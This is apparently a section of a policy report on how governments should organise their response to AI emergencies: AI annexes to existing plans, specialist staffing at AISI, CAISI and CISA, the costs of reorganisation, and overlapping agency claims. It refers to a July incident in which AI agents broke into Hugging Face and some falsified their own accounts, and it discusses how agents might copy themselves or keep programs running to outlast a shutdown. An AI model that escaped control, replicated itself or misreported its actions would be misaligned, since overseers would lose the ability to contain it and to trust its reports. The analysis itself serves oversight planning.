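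The boundary is less clear than they suggest. A model that copies itself would probably have to break into other computers, which is a cyber incident. At the NIST workshop, McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, argued that misuse also becomes a security incident when a company's hosted model answers a request it was supposed to refuse. On that view, the cyber team could claim the weapon-maker's case too. If specialists can classify the same event in two ways, two departments can each conclude in the first hours that the other is in charge.

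The July break-in was this kind of double event, and the existing American cyber plan suited only the half at Hugging Face. An annex could have dealt with the other half with one standing instruction: when a victim reports an AI-driven attack of unknown origin, ask the few companies capable of running such agents to check their logs. The FBI or CISA could have followed it at almost no cost, without a new office or coordinator. The instruction would not have helped on 5 July, when only OpenAI knew about the compromised server.

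Supporters of embedding reply that an annex can settle who is responsible by putting one department in charge whenever officials suspect that an AI system caused an emergency, until that department formally hands over to another. If an emergency involved an outbreak, a cyberattack and a market panic at once, the health, cyber and financial authorities would each follow their own plans, while the department named in the annex dealt with the model behind all three. Grundy and Sadler would use Australia's National Coordination Mechanism, which brings officials and companies together during emergencies. They want it to meet AI developers, data centre operators and safety experts before a crisis, settle who may authorise restrictions on a model, and test the arrangements in the national exercise programme.

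This is a good answer to who is in charge, and a government could act on it without reorganising anything. But an annex cannot give a department legal powers it lacks. Australia's critical infrastructure law does not treat frontier AI computing as a distinct source of risk, so Grundy and Sadler want the government to review the law and ensure that its rules on risk management, information sharing and, where relevant, emergency assistance cover large AI computing providers. Many of the models and companies would be overseas, beyond the reach of an Australian order. For those, the plan would depend on working lines of communication with other governments, above all the United States.

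## Whether AI emergencies need expertise that existing bodies lack

Adding an AI annex to a department's emergency plan does not give the department staff who understand AI models. This matters little if AI emergencies turn out to be mostly familiar emergencies with a new cause, because existing responders can handle those once their plans cover AI. If diagnosing and containing them takes rare knowledge, someone needs to have that knowledge beforehand, because officials will not have time to learn it during the emergency.

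The July break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to both views, because ordinary methods ended the intrusion but explaining it took specialists. Some tasks in an AI emergency clearly need specialists, and others clearly don't.

### Specialist and general tasks

Reading an agent's records is slow and easy to get wrong. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that estimated the cost of CAISI's work in 2026, says evaluators have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning. They check, for example, whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. In an emergency, they would also have to judge whether the agent's account was honest, since some of July's agents falsified theirs.

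Responders also need specialists to tell misuse from loss of control, since the two can look identical to the victim. If a person gave the agents their goal, the police need to find that person, and closing the account may end the attack. If the agents adopted the goal themselves, there may be nobody to arrest, and other copies of the model may be doing the same thing elsewhere. To tell which happened, a specialist would compare the agents' original instructions with what they did.

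Containment also requires specialist knowledge. Responders have to judge whether a shutdown will work, which depends on whether the agents can start new copies of themselves, hold passwords to other machines, or have left programs that will keep running without them. They also have to locate any remaining copies of the model, which may mean searching cloud accounts and data centres for files that a thief has renamed or altered. Someone who knows the model well may recognise a copy from the way it answers.

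None of this knowledge helps anyone evacuate a town, find hospital beds, decide which districts get electricity first or write a warning that people will follow. Emergency managers do that work, and few AI researchers have done it.

People could die if responders understand AI but not emergency management, or the reverse. Suppose AI agents attack an electricity grid. An emergency manager has the developer close the account behind the attack, then tells repair crews that they can safely return to work. An AI specialist would have asked whether the agents had already planted programs on other servers, because those programs could resume the attack while the crews are handling the lines. Now suppose a specialist has a misbehaving model shut down while ambulance dispatchers in several cities are using it to route their crews. Every copy stops at once, and nobody has told the dispatchers to switch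 to a backup. An emergency manager would have asked who depended on the model and warned them first.

The division between these tasks may shift as AI tools improve. Narayan told Parliament in October that two British pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. Government cyber teams can evidently use such tools. But finding a flaw in code is a better-defined task than working out why an agent did something, and July's outside investigators often found AI tools unreliable for explaining an agent's actions. Responders might also hesitate to trust a model's judgement of a closely related model that had just escaped control.

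### Where the experts are

Britain has the larger public team. In mid-2026 AISI listed funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its senior staff include people who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

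AISI has had access to models before their release, most recently Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but this access is not guaranteed. Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep it.

CAISI's $10 million is part of the $55 million that Congress set aside for NIST's AI research, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress for full funding. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund for the 2025 and 2026 budget years, which brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million. Transformer calculated in July that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, including the loan, and more than three times its staff.

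There is little doubt about the quality of CAISI's staff. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But its leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and ABC News reported in November that the head of NIST was doing both jobs.

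CISA is far bigger than either, but it has been shrinking and its strength is in networks. According to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, nearly 1,000 people have left since President Trump took office. That is almost a third of the workforce, which implies that roughly 2,000 remain. CISA plans to hire about 300 people. Members of Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office to examine how the cuts affect CISA's ability to do its job, because little is known about how it has replaced the lost knowledge. CISA has also had trouble getting access to the models it needs to understand. IFP found that it still lacked access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, weeks after the model's release.

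The intelligence agencies do not publish comparable figures for their AI specialists, but they have a formal role. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) notes that the president's order of 2 June gave tasks to the director of the National Security Agency as well as to the heads of CISA and the Treasury. The intelligence agencies know the most about foreign attackers and would be hard to replace if a hostile state had stolen a model, but that knowledge would be less useful if an American company's own AI agents had escaped from a test.

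Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Those companies have complete access to their own models and records, and no government has nearly as much.

### The CNAS report

In November 2025, eight months before the break-in, Egan, Michaels and Withers described AI risk as "a public problem in private hands" in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In their view, the government has the duty to protect the country, but the companies know how the models work and where they are weak. The companies in turn lack the government's knowledge of nuclear weapons, pathogens and foreign threats, much of which is secret. Since early 2024, for example, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to assess whether its models pose nuclear risks.

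Egan and colleagues also warn that it may be unclear whether a cyberattack or a biological incident involves AI. This is a problem if all the specialists work in a separate agency, because a health department that doesn't suspect AI has no reason to call them. They add that many of the most important responses to AI risks, such as stronger defences against disease and cyberattacks, lie outside AI and take time to build.

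Their advice divides the work between old and new bodies. CAISI would be the government's centre of technical expertise and its "interagency lead for AI risks", working alongside specialists in other departments. A working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council would coordinate policy and prepare options for using existing legal powers. CISA would update its cyber response playbooks with help from AI companies and run regular exercises with them. A full-time review board with the power to subpoena companies would investigate after an incident. Although they call CAISI the "lead", they give it mostly testing and advisory duties and do not put it in command of an emergency response.

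CAISI would need an estimated $59.2 million a year and 100 staff. The staffing list includes 20 general AI and evaluation scientists, ten cyber experts, ten biologists and ten people to monitor Chinese Communist Party influence in models. It has no separate line for incident response. Some of these specialists could respond to incidents, but only by leaving their other duties, which in a long emergency would include testing the next models.

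IFP later estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. It also estimated that a minimal version would need $26 million and could run basic tests, but could not work AI incident response into industry standards. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 budget year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

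### Permanent staff

A government can employ specialists itself, borrow them from other agencies, or keep outsiders on call. Its own staff have a big advantage because they are already in place when an emergency begins. By then they can have spent months testing models, and they already hold clearances. They also answer only to the government.

AI evaluation specialists are expensive by civil service standards. Egan and colleagues found that the best-paid post in NIST's AI evaluation budget for 2025 paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its evaluation team. AISI's September 2026 advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, offers £65,000 to £145,000. Nearly half of the top salary is a technical allowance added to normal civil service pay.

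Pay does not fully explain why AISI has built a much larger team than CAISI. At October's exchange rate, £145,000 was about $195,000, roughly the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. AISI's bigger budget must account for much of the difference, and early access to models and the freedom to publish research probably help too. CAISI has halted publishing, which may put off scientists who want to be known for their work.

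Security clearance can also delay new hires and so slow an agency's rebuilding. At CISA, the people awaiting clearance in September equalled about a quarter of those who had left (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). AISI asks for a baseline check before appointment and strongly prefers people eligible for a further counter-terrorism check. It may also be able to hire people of any nationality. This gives it more candidates, but a specialist with only baseline clearance could not normally read secret intelligence about a foreign attacker.

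Even a well-staffed institute may have few people available overnight. Keeping two specialists on duty around the clock takes at least nine people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or illness. An on-call rota would need fewer, but AISI and CAISI hire mainly for research and testing, and their staff contracts would need to include emergency duty.

Many permanent staff have conflicts of interest, because they come from AI companies and may hope to return. This is hard to avoid, since there are few other places to learn how a frontier model works. Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns partly out of hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. A government that rules out everyone who has worked at an AI company will have very few experts to choose from.

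### Secondment from other agencies

Officials on loan usually have clearances already, and their home agencies often keep paying them. They can start within days and bring useful contacts. An FBI agent at CAISI would know which field office to call about a stolen password, and a biologist from the Energy Department could judge whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work.

But secondment doesn't add to the number of experts, and few agencies have AI specialists to spare. IFP lists staff loans among the "piecemeal solutions" that would not be enough even for its minimal version of CAISI. The lending agency may also want its people back in an emergency, when the borrower needs them most. And if the two agencies disagree about who should lead, a secondee may find it hard to advise against the agency that will decide their next promotion.

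Lending specialists in the other direction may be more useful. If CAISI sent an engineer to CISA for six months, CISA's duty officers would learn what to ask about a misbehaving model, the engineer would learn how an emergency control room works, and each would know whom to call afterwards.

### Experts on call

Outside experts cost little between emergencies, and those who work with the newest models every day may know more than anyone in government. They can also arrive quickly if officials have arranged contracts, clearances and confidentiality terms in advance. Otherwise, lawyers could spend the first day of an emergency deciding what the experts may see.

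The United States could make such arrangements through its 44 federally funded research centres. NAIAC wanted to house its response team in one of these. Their staff can see sensitive data that ordinary contractors cannot. The Commerce Department already has a centre for cybersecurity, which the non-profit MITRE Corporation operates. Egan and colleagues suggest recruiting AI specialists through it, but want outsiders to complement rather than replace government staff because much of the work is secret.

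Engineers from a rival company would understand the technology, but they would also see a competitor's secrets and might gain from its embarrassment. Independent evaluators such as METR have less to gain, but they often rely on the companies for access to models, as METR did in July. There are also few of them, so if several companies had incidents in the same week, the companies and the government might all call the same people.

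A sensible government would combine permanent staff who can tell when an outside expert is wrong, secondees who connect them with other agencies, and a list of outside experts for emergencies too big for the permanent staff. Without the permanent staff, officials would have no independent way to choose between outside experts who disagreed.

### When the company is the main source of knowledge

In an emergency that starts at an AI company, the people who know most about the model work for the organisation that may be at fault. They could play down the danger to protect the company from lawsuits, or argue against a shutdown that would drive away customers. They may also be wrong, as OpenAI's on-call staff were on 27 June when they advised that the tests could continue.

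A company can make an honest mistake about the cause of its own security failure, as Microsoft did in 2023. In May that year, Chinese state-backed hackers broke into its cloud systems and read US government email. Microsoft published an explanation in September that, according to Egan and colleagues, got the cause wrong. The following April, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major hacks, blamed a "cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". An outside inquiry can correct a company's account, but one that takes months is too slow to guide the response to an emergency. The board was also part-time and could not compel companies to cooperate. Some became reluctant to share information during its next investigation, into Chinese intrusions in telephone networks. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in early 2025.

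Companies also have reasons to share less information before anything goes wrong. Egan and colleagues report that one frontier developer received legal advice not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation. They would pair the proposed review board's subpoena power with liability protections for companies that cooperate. That is reasonable as long as the protections don't cover liability for the harm itself.

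Britain's plans show how hard it is for a government to become independent of AI companies. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government could not rely on the companies alone to assess the risks. Less than two weeks later, the government announced £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million more in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The lab may well need these resources, but if one of the two companies' models helped someone make a pathogen, the lab's scientists could have to investigate a major supporter.

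A government can limit this dependence while still using the company's engineers. Officials can copy the original records before anyone summarises them, and have a second expert check the company's explanation. They can ask the company to demonstrate that the agents have stopped, rather than accept its assurance. Specialists who tested the model before the emergency can compare its behaviour with what they saw then. The company's engineers would still operate the controls and answer questions, but they would not be the only people deciding whether the danger was over.

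The government's own specialists matter most when the company is no help, which may sometimes happen because it is foreign or has released a model that anyone can download and alter. They can at least study a downloadable model without permission, as CAISI did when it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025.

### Expertise and command

Decision-makers may ignore even good experts. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. AISI cannot give orders either, but Transformer judged that it had more influence because it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and its findings reach regulators.

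CAISI's experience is a good reason to require whoever holds an emergency power to hear the specialists and to record the reasons for any decision to overrule them. It is a weaker reason to put the specialists in charge. They can estimate how likely a model is to spread, but an official who answers to the public should decide whether preventing that is worth cutting off a service that hospitals use. Putting the specialists in command could also strain the voluntary testing their knowledge depends on. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

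Exercises could show how much expertise is missing, and where. A government could give its existing cyber and emergency teams a realistic loss-of-control scenario, an AI annex to their emergency plans and a contact at the developer. If the teams found the cause and contained the incident, that would favour embedding AI in existing structures. If they succeeded only after a few specialists joined them, the better investment would be a specialist team and a coordinator to call it in. If the specialists understood the problem but the developer refused to act, the government would need an emergency power to compel the developer more than it would need additional expertise.

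The case for a dedicated body would be strongest if existing departments repeatedly failed to recruit specialists, keep them or give them time to prepare. CAISI's small budget and rapid changes of director suggest such a problem. But AISI built its much larger team inside an existing department, so CAISI's troubles may have more to do with money and political support than with being part of one.

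## How long new bodies take to work, and what reorganising costs

A dedicated body might hire and keep specialists where existing departments have failed, but it would need time to do so. Any new body has four dates: when the government announces it, when it legally exists, when it has its staff, and when it can handle a real emergency. Years can pass between the first date and the last.

A British prime minister can create a department essentially in a day, according to Tim Durrant of the Institute for Government, a think tank, in Government News' *UK report warns against rushed restructures*. The legal order that formally moves ministers' duties can follow months later, and it passes automatically unless a member of Parliament objects. An American president needs an act of Congress to create a department, so the law must pass before the department can be staffed.

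### From announcement to first test

| Body | Announced | Legally created | Staffed | First major test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Homeland Security | June 2002 | November 2002 | March 2003, when most of its 22 agencies moved in | Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 |
| CISA | House of Representatives passed the bill in December 2017 | November 2018 | Same day, with an existing directorate's staff | Russian hack of government networks, found in December 2020 |
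| UK Health Security Agency | August 2020 | April 2021 | October 2021, when it became fully operational | Omicron variant of Covid, November 2021 |
| White House pandemic preparedness office | 2022, in a Senate bill | December 2022 | Director started in August 2023; almost no staff by mid-2025 | Bird flu in American dairy cattle, from March 2024 |
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce, later AISI | April 2023 | Needed no law | Chair appointed in June 2023; first researchers by September | Has not had to run an emergency response |

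The Department of Homeland Security was assembled quickly for its size. Nine months after President George W. Bush proposed it, it had nearly all its agencies and roughly 180,000 staff. One of those agencies, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), had been independent, with direct access to the president. In a department mainly concerned with terrorism, FEMA lost that access and much of its disaster preparedness work, and many experienced people left. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, FEMA was slow to get buses, supplies and rescuers to the city. More than 1,000 people died in the storm and flood. In 2006 Congress returned most of the preparedness work to FEMA and let its head advise the president directly.

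The reorganisation was only part of the problem. The levees failed, state and city officials made serious mistakes, and FEMA's director had little experience with disasters. The agency had also coped better with four hurricanes in Florida in 2004, when it was already in the new department. Still, the capability that suffered was one the country already relied on. An AI department that took testers from CAISI and cyber responders from CISA would run the same risk, because both groups would be needed if an emergency happened during the move.

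CISA already had staff when it opened in 2018 because Congress had renamed and promoted a Homeland Security directorate that dated from 2007. Two years later it helped respond to Russia's SolarWinds hack, although a private security firm had discovered the intrusion. By the time CISA opened, the directorate had spent 11 years hiring people and getting to know the companies it helped, so CISA does not show that a government can build an agency quickly.

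The Frontier AI Taskforce is the closest precedent for a new AI body, and it was set up quickly. The government announced it with £100 million in April 2023, appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair it two months later, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now AISI, that November. It needed no legislation because it was a team inside a department. It had the prime minister's support and a narrow job, which was to recruit researchers and test models. It had no power over anyone, so nobody had to write rules or set up appeals. Even so, the institute did not publish its first test results until May 2024, 13 months after the announcement.

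Britain's Health Security Agency took longer. Between the first and second waves of Covid, ministers announced that they would merge Public Health England with the test-and-trace service and a new centre for analysing outbreaks. Public Health England's staff then worked through the worst winter of the pandemic in an organisation they knew would close. The new agency was in place when Omicron arrived, but its finances were so disordered that the government's auditor could not give an opinion on its first annual accounts.

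Congress created the White House pandemic office by statute, and the office took seven months to get a director. It lost nearly all its staff under the next president, although the statute was still in force. Supporters of a dedicated AI body often want Congress to establish it by statute so that a later president cannot easily abolish it. A statute would do more to keep the body in existence than to keep it able to work.

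The quick cases either kept a team together or gave a small new team one job. The slow ones merged several workforces with different pay, computers and habits, and the Health Security Agency had to do this while fighting an epidemic. *Subjecting Donald Trump's War against the Administrative State to Management Science* finds that government reorganisations take more than 14 months on average, compared with 11 in private companies, and that longer ones are much less successful. This is probably partly because difficult reorganisations both take longer and fail more often, in which case a tight deadline would not make them succeed.

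A new AI testing team could be useful within about a year. But a body that gives companies binding orders needs a law, lawyers, rules and an appeals process before it can safely issue them. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines apply to writing rules, so an office could meet all of them without having anyone on call at night.

### What a new department costs

The most careful British estimates come from two Institute for Government studies. *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010), which drew on 34 interviews with officials and outside experts, found that a wholly new department costs at least £15 million in its first year, just for the extra staff and buildings that a new team of ministers needs. *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019) again put the direct cost at £15 million or more, and added up to £34 million for lost productivity.

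The productivity figure comes from a simple formula, which Johnstone (2019), in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*, sets out. The institute assumes that 20% of staff lose 20% of their productivity for 10 months. Multiplying these together gives the loss as a share of one year's pay bill:

0.20 × 0.20 × 10/12 ≈ 3.3%

For the business and energy department that Theresa May created in 2016, this comes to £34 million. The figure rests on an assumption that the institute calls conservative, not on a measurement. If the same disruption lasted two years, the loss would be 8% of a year's pay.

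When departments merge, aligning salaries can cost far more than lost productivity. Creating the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001 cost an estimated £173 million: £140 million to bring two sets of salaries into line, £24 million in lost productivity and £9 million for set-up. The institute still counts the department as a success. Before the 2001 election, a committee of the two departments and the Treasury compared the options, ran local trials, and planned how to join the computer systems and the staff. Tony Blair chose the opposite of what the committee had recommended, but its work had already dealt with many of the problems. By contrast, the team that set up a new energy and climate department in 2008 had one night to prepare.

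These costs would be modest for a small AI body. If its pay bill were £20 million a year, lost productivity would be about £670,000 under the formula. The estimate of £15 million in direct costs is probably too high for an office without its own secretary of state and headquarters. Cost is therefore a weak objection to a new AI body unless it is a full department or merges staff on very different pay.

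The time a new body takes to work is a stronger objection. The 2010 report found that a new organisation takes at least two years to settle, and three or more to start producing the expected benefits. Meanwhile, its senior officials have to build the organisation while running its daily work. In an AI body, these officials would often be the people the government needed in an emergency.

Britain's 2020 merger of its foreign and aid ministries, described in Dunton's (2025) history of 20 years of reorganisations, shows how such changes can go wrong. The merger took more than two years and cost at least £24.7 million, not counting disruption and diverted effort. Computer problems hampered the new department's response to the fall of Kabul in 2021 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Between 2019–20 and 2022–23, annual turnover rose from 7.6% to 11.7% among senior civil servants and almost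 doubled, to 10.4%, in the grade just below.

Dunton also reports that staff from the aid ministry suddenly needed a higher level of security clearance, and that some could not apply for certain posts because of their nationality. AI researchers come from many countries, so a government that moved its AI testers into a national security department could lose some of the best of them for the same reasons.

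### The abolition of Britain's technology department

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) lasted less than three and a half years. Rishi Sunak created it in February 2023, and AISI developed within it. In July 2026, within hours of becoming prime minister, Andy Burnham announced that he would break it up. Dunlop writes in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, an Institute for Government commentary, that this came just as the department had got through the pain of being set up.

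The government moved AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. Science and the government's AI investment fund went to an enlarged business department. The Government Digital Service, which builds online public services and has an in-house AI team, went to the culture department. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reported that Narayan, the AI minister, would work across the Cabinet Office and the business department.

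On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a peer asked in the House of Lords which single department would own AI safety and regulation (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Anderson, answering for the government, later said where AISI would go but did not name a department that would own both. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, warned that a reorganisation of this kind takes about 12 months, in which time companies could produce three generations of frontier models. Anderson replied that a minister attending Cabinet would make sure the government kept up. Another peer expected the change to take up three months of civil servants' time.

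Anderson's main defence was that AI affects every department and so belongs at the centre of government. Durrant had similarly told Dunton that Theresa May's separate Brexit department failed partly because anything that affects the whole of government has to be run from the centre. Dunlop, Durrant's colleague, still thinks the break-up was a mistake, because the AI minister no longer has a united department behind him. She points out that the Government Digital Service struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

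That service has moved twice in two years. Keir Starmer's government took it from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in July 2024, and a Commons committee later found that delays from the move had helped to hold up the government's digital plans. The committee thought the service should have stayed in the Cabinet Office but judged it too late to reverse the move (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). Burnham moved the service again, to a third department.

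Two weeks after the announcement, ministers had still not said who would hold which responsibilities or where DSIT's staff would go, Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons committee, wrote to the three secretaries of state involved. As Markson (2026), in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, describes, she asked them to confirm:

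- whether a leaked list of where each team would go was accurate
- when each team would complete its move
- when ministers would have their final portfolios, and whether digital infrastructure and online safety would still have dedicated ministers

Onwurah cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the need for accountability. She asked for answers by 21 August, but the ministers' joint reply, listed in UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), is dated 8 September. The committee questioned six outside experts a week later. By then, with DSIT gone, the Commons was due to cut the committee's official remit to the Government Office for Science, a small advisory body, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). The MPs who had been pressing ministers about AI incidents would no longer formally oversee the department that housed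 AISI.

AISI seems to have come through the move fairly well. The government transferred it whole, and it was recruiting again by September. Any harm is more likely to be to its links with other teams. Both AISI and the culture department, which took over much of DSIT's digital work, are helping to plan for incidents involving AI agents. A disagreement between the AI and digital teams might now have to go to the prime minister, whereas before July one secretary of state could have settled it.

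Hillman (2026), in *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster*, argues that the people in charge matter more than the departmental arrangements. Narayan kept the AI brief, and Lord Vallance, who had left as science minister, returned within days to chair the AI Taskforce, which kept much of the experience in place. But a new structure that depends on two people is fragile, because either could leave at the next reshuffle.

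### When a new body breaks even

An invented example helps show when a reorganisation is worth the disruption. Suppose the reorganisation cuts the chance of handling an AI emergency well by 20 percentage points for two years, then raises it by 10 points permanently, while the yearly risk of an emergency stays constant.

In the first two years the government loses 2 × 20 = 40 points. From then on it gains 10 points a year, so it needs four more years to make up the loss, and the reorganisation breaks even after six. The actual level of risk doesn't affect this date, as long as it is the same every year. In general:

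years to break even = years of disruption × (1 + points lost ÷ points gained)

If the risk varies from year to year, each year's loss or gain has to be weighted by that year's risk. The table changes a few assumptions at a time.

| Example | Points lost | Years of disruption | Points gained afterwards | Yearly risk | Breaks even after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 2 | 10 | Constant | 6 years |
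| More effective body | 20 | 2 | 20 | Constant | 4 years |
| Slow merger | 20 | 3 | 10 | Constant | 9 years |
| Small team moved whole | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | Constant | 1 year |
| Danger comes early | 20 | 2 | 10 | Twice as high in the first two years | 10 years |
| Danger comes late | 20 | 2 | 10 | Doubles after two years | 4 years |
| Danger fades | 20 | 2 | 10 | Falls by a fifth every year | Never |

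Whether to reorganise depends as much on the timing of the risk as on the quality of the new body. Someone who expects the greatest danger in the next two years, when by Tarassenko's count six generations of frontier models could appear, should be very reluctant to reorganise the people who would deal with it. They should be much keener to reorganise early if they expect AI to become steadily more dangerous over a decade, because the disruption would then be over before the risk is greatest.

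The new body also has to last long enough to recover its cost. With the starting numbers, a body that lasted only as long as DSIT would recover about a third of that cost before the government closed it, and closing it would cause another period of disruption.

A new body does best when it takes on a job nobody is doing, because it has little to disrupt. In the United States, for example, no agency is clearly responsible for taking charge at an AI laboratory whose agents have escaped. A small office that took on that job and left CISA's responders where they are might lose only a few points for a few months. A department that absorbed CISA, CAISI and parts of the intelligence agencies would be more like Homeland Security in 2003, and could easily do worse than the starting case.

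The calculation treats all emergencies as equally serious. A body that made no difference to ordinary incidents but greatly improved the response to a catastrophe could be worth creating, even if it needed much longer to break even. Nobody has measured any of these numbers for an AI body, and the 20-point loss in particular is a guess.

### The cost of waiting

Supporters of a new body can reasonably reply that if a disaster would force the government to create one anyway, waiting only delays the disruption until the months after the disaster, when officials are exhausted and another attack may be coming. Disasters led to the creation of the Health Security Agency and, after the attacks of September 2001, Homeland Security.

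By the same arithmetic, if the government is certain to create the body eventually and the risk is constant, each year of delay loses one year of benefits, or 10 points. If the risk will double in two years, waiting until then also doubles the harm from disruption, from 40 points to 80. This is a strong argument for starting early, provided the government already knows which body it needs.

But some bodies set up during a crisis work quickly. Britain set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, and the first patient outside a trial received a Covid vaccine that December. The Cabinet Office attributes the taskforce's success to the fact that it was empowered and clearly accountable to the prime minister. The taskforce also had plenty of money and one well-defined job, and it could buy what it needed from companies that already knew how to make vaccines. An AI response team might be similarly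 quick if its job were to hire experts and get them to the right laboratory. It would have much more trouble creating a licensing system during an emergency.

Governments can also use the waiting time to write an AI annex, name a coordinator and rehearse. That would make the delay less harmful, but ministers could then more easily put off a decision indefinitely.

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, wants Congress to investigate before it reorganises anything. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission of congressional leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. It would have six months to produce an initial report on four questions:

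- What is the federal government's role, which capabilities does it have or urgently need, and what emergency action can it take in the meantime?
- What are the duties of companies that develop or use AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, agencies and allied governments share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

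Baird wants some measures to start right away, with the government requiring both independent reviewers inside AI companies and its own safety reviews.

Baird's precedents are useful because they did not all lead to new agencies. After the Cold War, some in Congress thought the CIA had lost its purpose. A commission recommended keeping it and turning the intelligence agencies towards newer threats such as terrorism. In 2002 the Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, convened a task force that within six months produced a plan for sharing intelligence. Agencies began to follow the plan before the 9/11 Commission reported. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security without waiting for that commission, and Bush signed the law establishing the department two days before the one establishing the commission.

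With the starting numbers above, delaying a worthwhile body by six months would lose 5 points, and a reorganisation that brought no lasting benefit would lose 40. A commission that could reliably spot a useless reorganisation would therefore be worth a six-month delay if there were at least a one-in-nine chance that Congress was about to approve one. That threshold is low, given how many departments Britain has created and then abolished within a few years. But the 9/11 Commission took 20 months to report. A delay that long would lose about 17 points, and the chance of a useless reorganisation would have to be nearly three in ten to justify it.

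## Whether another body brings conflict and duplication or a useful backup

A new AI body would have to work alongside agencies that already do part of its job, and critics expect turf conflict and duplication. Either problem can occur without the other, though people often raise them together.

Turf conflict is a dispute between agencies over which of them should do a task. Both may want it because it brings money and attention, or both may avoid it because it is risky and outside their main work. Duplication is two agencies doing the same task. In late 2024 CAISI, under an earlier name, and AISI jointly tested the same OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, which was duplication without conflict. Agencies can also be in conflict when neither is doing the task. This would happen if AI agents escaped from a laboratory and CISA and the Commerce Department each insisted that the other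 should send engineers, so that neither sent any.

A government should nearly always try to end turf conflict. Duplication is harder to judge, because a second agency may notice what the first one missed.

### Competing claims in Washington

At least five parts of the US government could claim responsibility for AI emergencies, based on their current work or on bills that would expand it.

| Claimant | Basis of the claim | What it could add | Main weakness |
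|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | CAISI's tests and export controls; new powers under the FRONTIER Act | Knowledge of how models behave | Little experience of running an emergency |
| Homeland Security | CISA's part in cyber response; new powers under the AI Kill Switch Act | Contacts with victims and operators of essential services | Few AI specialists and a shrunken CISA |
| Energy | National laboratories; a testing programme under a Senate bill | Secure supercomputers and nuclear expertise | No power to stop a model |
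| Intelligence agencies | Their part in cyber response; tasks under the June executive order | Secret information about foreign attackers | Less useful when the source is an American company's own test |
| White House | The president's AI task force and the national cyber director | Authority to settle disputes | Depends on other agencies' engineers |

The Energy Department's claim rests largely on the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The bill would give the department 90 days to set up a programme for testing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On request, developers would have to hand over a model's code, its training data and its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company that refused could not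 release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements and has no comparable access.

The programme would estimate how likely each model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, deception and threats to critical infrastructure, as well as serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition or the labour market. Loss of control includes any departure from rules set by a model's designers or operators, so it would arguably cover a chatbot that ignored an instruction to keep its answers short. The Energy Department would use the test results to recommend ways of containing dangerous models and to plan for contingencies, but it could not order a company to carry out those plans.

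Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the bill also lacks a standing system for reporting incidents. It quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who argues that governments need these reports as well as tests because testing before release cannot find every problem. The article says the Department of Energy has deep experience in supercomputing and national security research, but predicts that industry and civil liberties groups will ask why an energy department should decide which AI models reach the market.

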